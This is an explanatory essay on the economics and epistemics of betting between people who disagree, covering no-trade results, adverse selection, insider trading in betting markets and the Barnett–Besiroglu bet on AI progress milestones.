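People who agree completely can also bet with each other if at least one of them gains something besides the expected winnings. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk $1 million of her own money. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30% puts up the money in exchange for half of the $10 million profit, and expects to gain $800,000 on average. Their beliefs differ, but the deal does not depend on the difference, because there are many probabilities of success they could agree on and both still want the deal.

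People may also bet because they enjoy it. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) worried that participants in their experiment might trade simply because not trading was boring. Others may bet for publicity. If a public bet brings each side attention worth $5, both can gain from betting at a price they agree is fair. Such motives also make an offer less suspicious. If Ben obviously enjoys betting, his offer is weaker evidence that he has read an engineer's report.

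Another possibility is that some people bet badly and others know it. Since the mid-1980s, many models of financial markets have included *noise traders*, who are willing to lose money. According to *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade*, these models rely on noise traders to explain how informed speculators can trade. The paper offers an alternative in which every trader is rational and some trade happens because it is a useful experiment. Noise traders matter to Ann only if Ben might be one, and the fact that foolish bettors exist does not show that he is.

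An outside sponsor can also pay people to reveal what they know. Hanson designed an automated market maker for this purpose. The sponsor posts a probability, and anyone may change it. In one version, a person who moves it from r to s receives 100 × ln(s/r) dollars if the event happens and 100 × ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a payment to the sponsor. If the starting probability is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most about $69 in total.

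With a sponsor, Ann and Ben can each expect to gain in the example with one clue each, where no price left both expecting to gain from a bet with each other. Ann's good clue raises her credence to 2/3, so she moves the posted probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and expects to gain about $5.70. Ben sees the change and infers that her clue was good. His own clue is bad, so he moves the probability back to 1/2 and expects to gain about $5.90. Each expected to profit from private evidence when they moved the probability, even though they share a prior and end up in agreement. Their payments cancel out in this case, but the sponsor loses money on average when the two clues point the same way.

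Nothing Ben does afterwards changes Ann's payment, and the sponsor deals with everyone without choosing a side. Adverse selection would be a poor explanation for her refusing to take part in such a market. The posted probability may already reflect what better-informed people know, but she can take that into account before she changes it. One weakness of the scheme is that someone who can trade more than once may profit by holding information back at first.

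### Are the two sides being honest?

Different priors seem the most likely of these explanations for a large and lasting disagreement between two people who have stated their views clearly. Cowen and Hanson agree that Aumann's result still holds when most of its assumptions are relaxed, but not when the assumption of common priors is. Whether it is rational to have different priors is controversial, so they ask instead whether typical disagreements are honest. They call a disagreement honest if the people in it meet the standards of rationality to which they hold others, so a person can be dishonest in this sense without lying.

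Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people are not fundamentally truth-seekers, and that self-deception keeps them from noticing. They argue that people tend to believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Mood, framing and other accidents affect each person's first opinion, and someone who trusts their own reasoning more than other people's will then keep that opinion. This could produce an endless supply of disagreements. Yet people readily criticise the same self-favouring beliefs in others.

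Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. They assume that one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics is an honest truth-seeker who understands the theory of disagreement, and that each academic has a thousand long conversations. About ten pairs of such people should then have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing, except on a few matters such as values. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some relationships like those in a cult or between a fan and an idol. This evidence is fairly weak, because two people who quietly stopped disagreeing would attract little attention. Their point about double standards is stronger, because readers can check it against their own arguments.

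If Cowen and Hanson are right about Ann, she should move her credence towards Ben's. Turning down his bet while still saying 0.75 would not solve the problem.

### Where priors come from

In a later paper, *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson argues that different priors are usually irrational as well. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose the first starts with a credence of 0.7 that it is finite, and the second with 0.3. Each can ask how they got that prior, perhaps through genes or upbringing, and can imagine not yet knowing which prior they would receive. Hanson calls the beliefs they would hold at that point a *pre-prior*.

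Hanson's main assumption is that someone who started from their pre-prior and then learned which priors everyone had received should arrive at their own prior. Formally, if q is a person's pre-prior, p is the prior they received and E is any event, then q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E).

The first astronomer's pre-prior must therefore give a finite universe a probability of 0.7 if the priors were assigned as they actually were, and 0.3 if the two astronomers had received each other's priors. These probabilities can differ only if the assignment of priors is evidence about the size of the universe. The first astronomer must believe that they would have received the lower prior only in circumstances where a finite universe was less likely, and that the second astronomer's prior carries no further information. But the ordinary rules of inheritance are the same for both astronomers, and genes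 for optimism do not depend on the size of the universe. If the astronomers accept this, they should have the same prior.

The argument allows people to keep different priors if they also disagree about where priors come from. It also depends on the condition linking prior and pre-prior, which people can reasonably question. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later online essay, describes the argument as "not clearly right" but important if it is right. One reply is that every chain of justification has to start somewhere, so a person need not abandon a starting point just because its origin was partly accidental. Still, Ann should be uneasy if her only explanation for trusting the contractor's record is that she has always been an optimist.

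A more general reply is that evidence often does not settle how much weight to give it. Data on eight bridges built by one contractor and on fifty in the region are both relevant, and no agreed formula combines them. Gilboa and colleagues know of no objective way to measure the probability of a given oil price next year, but they think people can still sensibly argue about it and try to persuade one another.

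Economists have also questioned what a common prior means for people who never went through a stage without information. According to Morris's slides, Faruk Gul argued in 1998 that it is meaningless in such cases to attribute all differences in belief to differences in information, and Yossi Feinberg replied in 2000 by showing that the assumption can be stated in terms of people's present beliefs alone. On Feinberg's definition, people have a common prior if and only if there cannot be common knowledge that they disagree about something. But Morris points out that this makes the no-trade theorem nearly circular, because assuming a common prior becomes equivalent to concluding that people cannot have common knowledge that they want to bet. Ann could hardly rely on that assumption while openly disagreeing with Ben.

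### How far the theorem excuses a refusal

Suppose Ann still puts the probability at 0.75 after a long public argument, and she cites the no-trade theorem when she refuses to buy Ben's ticket at 60 cents. If the theorem's assumptions hold, she is right to refuse, but she should also have given up 0.75, because she and Ben should have reached the same probability. If she keeps 0.75 because she weighs the shared evidence differently, she and Ben have different priors that they have not yet bet on, so the theorem does not apply.

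The theorem gives Ann a better excuse to refuse a bet before she has heard what Ben thinks. The excuse weakens as they talk, because her credence should change as she learns from him.

If Ann wants to keep disagreeing with Ben and still refuse the bet, her reason has to be adverse selection. People with different priors can also have private information, and Morris suggests that economists who drop the common prior should still treat it as rational to learn from other people's willingness to trade. For example, Ann might suspect from Ben's eagerness to bet that he has seen an engineer's report, and lower her credence from 0.75 to 0.55. She would still disagree with his 0.40, but 60 cents would now be too much to pay for the bet.

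Unlike the theorem, this defence depends on how likely Ben is to know something and on the price he offers. It also justifies refusing only at some prices. Morris showed in 1997 that when two people have different priors and both may have private information, each will refuse to bet over a range of prices but will accept if the odds are good enough. If this is Ann's reason for refusing to pay 60 cents, there should be some lower price at which she would buy.

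## How good must the odds be when the other side may know more?

If Ann refuses to pay 60 cents for Ben's ticket because he may have read an engineer's report, she needs a way to work out what price would account for that possibility. Economists first studied this problem in sales of ordinary goods, where the seller may know more than the buyer about the item.

### Used cars

Akerlof (1970) asked in *The Market for "Lemons"* why cars lose so much value as soon as they leave the showroom. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is good or a "lemon". Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars do not want to sell at that price, so most cars on sale are lemons.

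Akerlof gave an example in which this effect destroys the whole market. Suppose the cars in a town are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. (The dollar amounts are not Akerlof's.) If buyers offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so a buyer loses $250 on average. If buyers offer $600 instead, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the average car still on sale is worth $450 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although each would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

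The term adverse selection comes from insurance, where Akerlof found the same problem. Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. Raising the premium did not help, because the healthier applicants then dropped out, leaving the insurer with people who expected to need treatment.

A used car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, which leaves some room to compensate for the risk of a lemon. A money bet leaves no such room, because it only moves money from one person to the other. But every car owner knows something about their own car, while Ben may know nothing special about the bridge. How much Ann should pay depends on how likely he is to know something.

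### Putting a price on suspicion

In a simple model of this problem, only Ben can have inside knowledge. With probability m, he knows whether the bridge will open on time and offers to bet only on the winning side. Otherwise he knows nothing and picks a side at random. Suppose he offers to bet against the bridge, which means selling Ann a ticket:

- If the bridge will be on time, Ben makes this offer only if he is ignorant and happens to pick the wrong side. The probability of that is (1 − m)/2.
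- If the bridge will be late, he makes this offer whenever he knows the outcome, and half the time when he does not. The probability is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2.

The offer is therefore (1 − m)/(1 + m) times as likely if the bridge will be on time as if it will be late. Ann should multiply her odds ratio by this ratio. If Ben offers to bet for the bridge, she should multiply by the inverse, (1 + m)/(1 − m).

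Suppose Ann's credence before the offer is 0.70, an odds ratio of 7/3, and m is 0.2. Ben's offer to bet against the bridge multiplies her odds ratio by 2/3, which lowers her credence to 0.61. His offer to bet for it multiplies the ratio by 3/2, which raises her credence to 0.78. She should buy a ticket from Ben only if it costs less than 61 cents, and sell him one only if he pays more than 78 cents. Between those prices she should refuse to bet either way, and this refusal range grows quickly as m rises.

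| Probability that Ben knows the outcome (m) | Ann buys a ticket below | Ann sells a ticket above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.05 | 68 cents | 72 cents |
| 0.2 | 61 cents | 78 cents |
| 0.5 | 44 cents | 88 cents |
| 0.8 | 21 cents | 95 cents |

Ann can also start from the price and work out how much suspicion would justify refusing. Her original credence of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, and a 60-cent price corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. She should therefore refuse if Ben's offer at least halves her odds, which happens when m is 1/3 or more. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that Ben knows the outcome, the ticket is still a good buy, and adverse selection doesn't justify refusing it.

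The relevant probability is the chance that Ben knows the outcome *given that he has offered a bet*. This can be much higher than the share of informed people. Suppose 5% of the people Ann argues with know the outcome and all of them offer to bet, while only 10% of the others offer. Then about 34% of the offers she receives come from people who know, and that is just enough for her to refuse the 60-cent ticket.

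Ben may also have good information without being certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he has read an engineer's report, the report is right 80% of the time, and he always bets the way it points. In general, m is the chance that he has the report multiplied by the difference between its chance of being right and its chance of being wrong. Ann should therefore use an m of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

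It also matters that we assumed Ben picks a side at random when he knows nothing about the project. If Ann knows that he always bets against construction projects when he has no information, his offer to bet against this one is weaker evidence of a delay. With m at 0.2, the offer lowers her credence from 0.70 to 0.65 rather than 0.61. But if he offered to bet *for* the bridge, she could infer that he knew it would open on time.

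### Market makers and bookmakers

Stock market dealers have a similar problem. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who posts a price for buying a share and a higher price for selling one. Traders arrive one at a time. Some are insiders, others trade for ordinary reasons such as needing cash, and the dealer cannot tell them apart. The dealer has no costs, and competition keeps average profit at zero. Even so, the dealer needs a gap between the two prices to recover the losses to insiders from everyone else.

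In one of their examples, a share is worth either $11 or $1, and insiders know which. The other traders are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the price. If the dealer's credence in the higher value is 0.70, the share is worth $8 on average. If one trader in five is an insider, the dealer breaks even by selling at $8.78 and buying at $7.09. These prices correspond to credences of 0.78 and 0.61, which match Ann's when m is 0.2 because the calculation is the same.

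In Glosten and Milgrom's account, the dealer's selling price is what the dealer will think the share is worth after learning that someone wants to buy it, so learning that a trade has happened never makes the dealer regret it. Someone who quotes their original estimate instead suffers from the winner's curse, losing money on average because they ignored the bad news in having their offer accepted. Likewise, if Ann pays 65 cents for Ben's ticket when her credence is 0.70 and m is 0.2, she expects to gain 5 cents but loses about 4 cents on average.

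A dealer who trades all day can learn from each trade, while Ann, who is considering a single bet, has only one offer to learn from. In the example, a purchase raises the dealer's credence from 0.70 to 0.78, and a sale would then bring it back to 0.70. If purchases keep outnumbering sales, the price approaches $11 and the insiders lose their advantage. Doubling the share of insiders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the gap between the prices at any given credence, but prices then come to reflect most of the inside information in about a quarter of the time.

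The market can also shut down. In a version of the example where ordinary buyers drop out as the price rises, the dealer may not break even at any selling price once 30% of traders are insiders. Without trades, nobody else learns what the insiders know, so the market stays closed until the information comes out some other way.

The economist Hyun Song Shin applied similar ideas to bookmakers in a series of papers. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, concluded that a bookmaker facing better-informed gamblers should follow a square-root rule, so that if one horse is four times as likely to win as another, a ticket on it costs only twice as much. This makes tickets on outsiders worse value than tickets on favourites. Many studies have found this pattern, which economists call favourite–longshot bias, in real betting markets.

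Fear of insiders might cause this because someone's willingness to back an unlikely outcome conveys more information than their willingness to back a likely one, as Morris notes in discussing *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin 1992). When m is 0.2, Ann should charge about 11% more than her own estimate for a ticket on an event with a 70% chance, but almost 50% more for a ticket on an event with a 2% chance.

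Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, doubts that insiders explain much of the bias. In Shin's 1991 model, ordinary gamblers' beliefs are unrelated to the real probabilities, and the square-root rule is the same however many insiders there are. The bias comes from disagreement among the ordinary gamblers. In the 1992 model, insiders do cause the bias, but only because ordinary gamblers bet regardless of the odds. Whelan points out that real gamblers care about the odds. For example, off-site betting doubled in the year after Britain replaced a tax on bets with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001.

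Whelan also calculated how many insiders a bookmaker could face and still make a profit, assuming ordinary gamblers' estimates are spread within six percentage points of the true probability and handling each bet costs 2% of the stake. If insiders place 2.5% of the bets, the bookmaker can profit only on matches where the favourite has more than a 67% chance of winning. If they place 5%, the favourite needs more than an 85% chance, and with many more insiders than that, the bookmaker loses money on every match. People who disagree by only a few points have little to gain from betting with each other, so even a slight fear of insiders can stop them.

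Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, proposed estimating the share of insiders in betting markets from bookmakers' margins. Schnytzer (2007), in *The Inside Track*, describes an application of this method to 1,796 horse races in Melbourne, which put the share at just over 2%, close to several British estimates. These figures assume that Shin's model correctly explains bookmakers' margins.

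More recent evidence comes from Polymarket, an online market where people bet on news events. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of Polymarket's complete trading history, covering 1.72 million accounts. They classed 3.14% of accounts as an informed minority whose trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. They also identified 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, as possibly trading on non-public information. Of the documented insider cases, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, like the bet on the bridge.

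If Ann used an m of 0.02 or 0.03, her refusal range would be only two or three cents wide. But those figures are shares of accounts, and the share of bets made by people who know something could be higher, since they may bet far more often or for larger amounts. Ben also differs from a random bettor because he chose to offer Ann this bet, and she may know something about his job and his friends that makes m much higher or lower.

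### When both sides may have evidence

Oddly, when Ben is ignorant in the one-sided model, he accepts 61 cents or less from Ann for a ticket she would otherwise value at 70, without asking whether she might know something. Morris's 1997 model covers a more careful Ben, who has his own opinion about the bridge and his own suspicions about Ann.

In his main example, each person sees a clue, a number s between 0 and 1. High numbers are more common if the event will happen and low ones if it will not. The probability density of s is 2s in the first case and 2(1 − s) in the second, so a clue of s multiplies a person's odds ratio by s/(1 − s). A clue of 0.5 changes nothing, 0.75 triples the ratio and 0.25 divides it by three. The two clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. Both people know each other's starting probabilities and how the clues work, but not each other's clue. An outsider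 names a price, the two decide simultaneously whether to accept, and the bet goes ahead only if both do.

Suppose Ann starts at 0.75, Ben starts at 0.25 and the price is 50 cents. If they ignored each other's reasons for accepting, Ann would buy a ticket whenever her clue was at least 0.25, and Ben would sell whenever his was at most 0.75. They would bet about 53% of the time. But Ben's acceptance is bad news for Ann, since it means his clue was at most 0.75. Allowing for this, she needs a clue of at least 0.36. By the same reasoning, Ben needs one of at most 0.64. Each can now infer more from the other's acceptance, so both become stricter again. Both thresholds eventually settle at 0.5, and Ann and Ben bet only about 19% of the time.

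To find the thresholds in general, suppose Ann buys if her clue is at least a and Ben sells if his is at most b. The probability that Ben's clue is at most b is b² if the bridge will be on time and b(2 − b) if it will be late, so his acceptance multiplies Ann's odds ratio by b/(2 − b). By a similar calculation, her acceptance multiplies his by (1 + a)/(1 − a). Let A and B be their starting odds ratios and P the odds ratio of the price. Someone whose clue is exactly at their threshold should be indifferent between betting and not betting, which gives two equations:

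A × a/(1 − a) × b/(2 − b) = P

B × b/(1 − b) × (1 + a)/(1 − a) = P

Since both expressions equal P, they equal each other, and rearranging gives:

A/B = (1 + a)/a × (2 − b)/(1 − b)

Any bet requires a to be below 1 and b to be above 0, which makes both factors on the right greater than 2, so A must be more than four times B. This is Morris's result that no bet can occur unless the starting odds ratios differ by more than a factor of four. When Ann's clue is barely good enough for her to accept, Ben knows only that it is at least that good. Clues that would lead her to accept are much better than that on average, so he treats her acceptance as evidence at least twice as strong as the clue she actually has. She does the same with his acceptance, so their initial disagreement must outweigh both effects.

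If two people start with credences of 0.75 and 0.25, their odds are 3 and 1/3, which differ by a factor of nine, so they can bet. If they start with 0.60 and 0.30, their odds are 1.5 and about 0.43, which differ by a factor of 3.5, so they won't bet at any price, even though they disagree by 30 percentage points.

Ann and Ben's earlier credences of 0.75 and 0.40 differ by a factor of 4.5 in odds terms, which is only just enough for them to bet at all. At a price of 60 cents, Ann will buy only if her clue is above about 0.89, and Ben will sell only if his is below about 0.11. Both conditions hold about one time in 400. If each ignored what the other's acceptance meant, they would bet about 40% of the time.

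The factor of four depends on the clues in this example, some of which are almost conclusive. Suppose instead that each person's clue can only double or halve their odds ratio, as in the earlier example with one clue each. Ann's credence then stays at or above 0.60, and Ben's at or below 0.57. At 58 cents, both will accept the bet whatever their clues, so neither learns anything from the other's acceptance and the bet always goes ahead. Two people with these opinions might bet every time or almost never, depending on how strong they think the other's private evidence could be.

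Sometimes no price is low enough for Ann to buy. In Morris's example, if she starts at 0.75, Ben starts at 0.40 and her clue is a neutral 0.5, she should refuse to buy at any price, even one cent. A careful Ben who originally thought a ticket was worth 40 cents will sell it for one cent only if his clue is extremely bad. In the one-sided model, there is always a price low enough for Ann, because an ignorant Ben will sell at any price. So Ann may be sincere if she says she would refuse Ben's ticket even at 10 cents, but only if she believes he would never sell so cheaply out of ignorance, carelessness or an honest difference of opinion.

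Better evidence can make people less willing to bet. Morris found that improving one person's information tends to widen both that person's refusal range and the other person's. If Ben learns that Ann has started talking to the bridge's engineers, he will be more careful about betting with her. If he still accepts, that is stronger evidence against her side of the bet, so she has to be more careful too.

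### When better odds make someone less willing

In all these examples, anyone who would buy a ticket at one price would also buy it at a lower one. Morris showed that this can fail when there are only a few possible clues. Suppose Ann starts with a credence of 5/6 and Ben with 1/2, and each sees either a good clue, which doubles their odds, or a bad clue, which halves them. Ann's clue is bad, which lowers her credence to 5/7 (about 0.71).

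At 70 cents, Ben will sell whether his clue is good or bad, because even a good one raises his credence only to 0.67. Ann learns nothing from his acceptance, so she buys. At 65 cents, he will sell only if his clue is bad. Ann would then learn from his acceptance that both clues are bad, which would lower her credence to 5/9, or about 0.56, so she refuses to buy at 65 cents even though she would buy at 70. She will buy again only if the price falls to about 56 cents.

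An observer who saw Ann refuse the cheaper ticket would probably think she was confused or had never meant to bet. Morris proved that for any finite set of clues, some starting probabilities produce this effect. But the effect depends on Ben's behaviour changing suddenly at 67 cents, and on Ann knowing that exact price. If the possible clues vary smoothly enough, as in the example with the factor of four, a lower price never makes Ann less willing to buy. People rarely know precisely what evidence others might have, so someone who accepts one price and refuses a better one should have a specific explanation.

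### Bet or update

Some writers on rationality summarise the lesson of these models as "bet or update". When someone offers you a bet that looks good by your stated credence, you should either take it or change your credence until the bet no longer looks good.

This is right in the one-sided model. Suppose Ann's credence that the bridge will open on time is 0.70, she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben knows the outcome, and he offers her a ticket for 60 cents. His offer lowers her credence to 0.44, so she is right to refuse. But it would then be inconsistent to keep telling people that her credence is 0.70, because she would be leaving Ben's possible knowledge out of her forecast after using it to refuse the bet.

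If she refuses because of what Ben may know about the bridge, it follows only that her new credence should be at most 0.60, not that she must adopt Ben's opinion.

The rule does not apply if Ann refuses for an unrelated reason, such as doubting that Ben will pay. She can then keep her forecast, but she should give that reason instead of citing adverse selection.

Having a policy of refusing bets also differs from refusing an offer. Before anyone offers her a bet, Ann can consistently say that her credence is 0.70 but that she will not bet with Ben at prices between 61 and 78 cents. With m at 0.2, she thinks there is a 46% chance that an offer from Ben would be against the bridge, which would lower her credence to 0.61, and a 54% chance that it would be for the bridge, which would raise it to 0.78. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.70. Leamer (1986), in *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective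 Probabilities*, suggested that researchers should publish buying and selling prices for bets on the claims in their scientific reports and back them with money. They would then be stating a refusal range in advance while keeping their estimate inside it.

In Morris's model, this can also be true after someone has named a price. Suppose Ann's credence starts at 0.75, Ben's starts at 0.25, and Ann's clue is neutral. When an outsider suggests 60 cents, she should refuse, because she would pay Ben at most 50 cents. But she does not yet know whether he accepted, so her credence is still 0.75. It should fall to 0.54 if she learns that he accepted and rise to 0.91 if she learns that he refused. An onlooker who inferred from her refusal alone that her credence was below 0.60 would be wrong.

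Philosophers have made the same distinction. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, argue that someone with a credence of 1/2 should accept a bet at even odds only under certain conditions. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* discusses cases where a bet going ahead is itself evidence about the event, and notes that this usually happens when another person offers the bet. Before deciding, Ann needs to consider her credence on the assumption that the bet goes ahead. She has to adopt that credence only if she learns that the bet is going ahead, and she has learned this when Ben himself makes the offer.

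Ann should therefore update her credence when someone offers her a bet, even if she never bets. If Ben offers to bet against the bridge and there is a 20% chance that he knows the outcome, her credence should fall from 0.70 to 0.61. If three people independently made such offers, it should fall to 0.41, but it should fall much less if all three were relying on the same newspaper article.

It is hard to say how much a particular offer should count as evidence. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, imagines a stranger who offers you a bet at two to one on an election that you think is a toss-up, and asks whether it matters if the stake is $10 or $10,000. A large bet is a better sign that the stranger has information. Someone who updates too little will lose money to better-informed people, but someone who adopts the other person's probability whenever they offer to bet five cents will be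 very easy to fool. One commenter pointed out that bookmakers accept small losses to get this information, by letting informed gamblers bet only small amounts and then changing the odds in response.

Rischel also describes a case where both betting and updating seem wrong. Two superintelligent beings can predict both the election and your reaction to any bet. One mainly wants your money, so it offers only bets you will accept and lose. The other mainly wants to mislead you, so it offers only bets you will refuse and that will make your beliefs less accurate. If you tend to accept, the offer probably came from the first, and if you tend to refuse and update, it probably came from the second. The best policy is to refuse without updating, so you still think the bet is good but won't take it. Another commenter replied that if the predictions were good enough, neither being would approach someone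 with that policy.

The example is far-fetched, but a milder version can easily happen. If everyone knows that Ann never bets, Ben can offer her $1,000 at any odds without risk, just to make her forecast look doubtful. His offer is weak evidence about the bridge, so she has little reason to change her credence. An offer open to anyone is much better evidence, because he could lose money on it.

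## How can the terms of a bet be tilted against the person who accepts?

Ben may have an advantage over Ann even if he knows nothing special about the bridge. In the musical *Guys and Dolls*, the gambler Sky Masterson recalls his father's warning that a man will one day show him a brand-new deck of cards and offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear. Daily Speculations, a website about markets, quotes the father's advice to refuse, because "you're going to wind up with an ear full of cider". The stranger chose the trick, the deck and the moment, and he probably would not offer the bet without a way to win it, even though it looks like a sure win for the person who accepts because no ordinary jack can do this.

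### Choosing the question, the words and the date

Ben can choose which disagreement to bet on. Suppose Ann makes fifty forecasts, each with a credence of 0.75. Forty of them have an 80% chance of coming true, and the other ten have only a 55% chance. On average 75% of her forecasts will come true, so her credences are accurate as a group. If someone picked forecasts at random and sold her tickets on them at 65 cents, she would gain an average of 10 cents per ticket. If Ben sells her tickets only on the ten weak forecasts, she loses an average of 10 cents per ticket. He can do this without any private information if he notices which forecasts Ann made carelessly.

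Ben may also do this without meaning to. If he spent the winter reading about delays to construction projects, he will notice Ann's forecast about the bridge and object to it, but ignore her forecasts about wheat prices. People tend to offer bets on the questions they have studied most. Ann will lose just as much as if he had searched her forecasts for the weakest one.

A bet can be decided by its wording rather than by the disagreement that led to it. *Time* magazine chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025. According to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*, the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi both decided that people who had bet on "AI" had lost, because the people who build AI are not themselves AI. Bettors had spent more than $6 million on "AI" on Polymarket alone, and they were right about the subject of the cover. Astral Codex Ten's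 *Mantic Monday* reports that bettors now have a rude word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality in the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won. Whoever writes those rules has usually thought longer about the borderline cases, and may know which side would win them.

Changing a bet's date can matter as much as changing its price. Suppose Ann's credence that the bridge will open by 30 June is 0.75, but only 0.55 for 15 June, because the bridge still has to pass an inspection. Ben's 60-cent ticket, which pays $1 if the bridge opens in time, is worth 15 cents more to her than it costs with the later date and 5 cents less with the earlier one. Leaving the date open can also help one side. Damon Runyon supposedly based his character Sky Masterson on a real gambler who bet that he could drive a golf ball 500 yards, at a time when experts managed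 little more than 200. The gambler waited until winter and hit the ball onto a frozen lake.

### Changing the outcome, or not paying

Ben may be able to affect the result. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, study people who disagree about something and can bet only on an outcome that one or both of them can change. They show that the stakes must not exceed the cost of changing it. Suppose Ben manages the building site and would lose a $500 bonus if he deliberately delayed the opening. If he has sold Ann one $60 ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens on time, a delay saves him $100, which is less than the bonus. If he has sold her ten tickets, a delay saves him $1,000, and he will delay the opening even if the bridge is ready. Ann can't rule this out by bargaining over the price, because a delay saves Ben the full payout whatever she paid for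 the tickets.

Ben may also fail to pay. If Ann pays $60 now and has a credence of 0.75 that she will win, she needs at least an 80% chance that he will pay the $100 when he owes it, just to break even. If they settle up afterwards instead, she needs only a 50% chance, because she keeps her $60 if he defaults. She should also ask whether the event that wins her the bet would leave him unable to pay. Someone who bets that there will be no financial crash may owe the money just after a crash has wiped out their savings.

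### The winner's curse for open offers

If Ben publishes an offer that anyone can accept, he is in the same position as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer. Like Hartigan's meteorologists, the people who accept will be those most confident that his price is wrong.

How much Ben should worry depends on how many people saw the offer and how many accepted. Suppose he thinks an event has a 50% chance and offers 60-cent tickets that pay $1 if it happens. Each reader has seen a separate clue, which is good with probability 2/3 if the event will happen and 1/3 if it won't. Readers accept if their clue is good. If only one person reads the offer, and that person accepts, the event's probability rises to 2/3, so Ben has sold a ticket worth about 67 cents for 60.

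If ten people read the offer and Ben sells one ticket to the first person who accepts, he learns almost nothing from the sale. Whether or not the event is going to happen, at least one reader will almost certainly have a good clue, so the ticket is still worth only about 50 cents. But if he sells to everyone who accepts, he loses about 7 cents per ticket on average, because on average he sells twice as many tickets when the event is going to happen as when it isn't.

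If only one person in a large audience accepts a bet, that is weak evidence that the proposer is wrong, unless the price is so bad for the taker that only someone with very good information would accept it. If far fewer people accept than the proposer expected, that may be evidence that the proposer is right.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on AI progress

In April 2022, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, wrote that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who held such views. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and people with short timelines expect it soon. The bet was about seven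 milestones:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- A laboratory trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.
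- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot loads a dishwasher and puts the dishes away reliably, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of the milestones happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. This was equivalent to selling a ticket that paid $1 if two or more milestones happened, at 50 cents for the first date and 75 cents for the second. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the later one.

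The "no more than one" rule was riskier for the proposers than it may sound. If each of the seven milestones had an independent 25% chance, two or more would happen about 56% of the time. Someone could think that each milestone was unlikely and still expect to lose at even odds.

Some readers thought the terms were unfair to the other side. One pointed out that a person who saw a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI need not be 75% confident of two milestones, so refusing the bet was consistent with the original claim. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them far more likely. Others objected that money would be worth little to the winner if AI caused a catastrophe. They suggested copying the doomsday bet between Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid in advance and Yudkowsky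 would repay him with winnings if the world survived. This solves the problem for the person who expects catastrophe, but the one who pays in advance has to trust the other to pay years later.

By the summer of 2022, Google had achieved a much better score on MATH, and Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those probabilities, he no longer expected to profit from either. He conceded on 16 March 2023, although he did not think he had strictly lost yet. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both paid.

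Barnett's own retrospective suggests that the bet would have been a poor one whoever had accepted it, and that the information showing this was public. This differs from a winner's curse, in which the offer would have been reasonable against a typical reader and the two men would have lost because the people who accepted were better informed. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he later downloaded it he found many problems that needed only a standard formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model, so it was weak evidence of what newer systems could do. Spending on computing power would have passed his threshold if the existing trend had continued. He also concluded that 100,000 miles was not very far, since most people drive much more than that in a lifetime.

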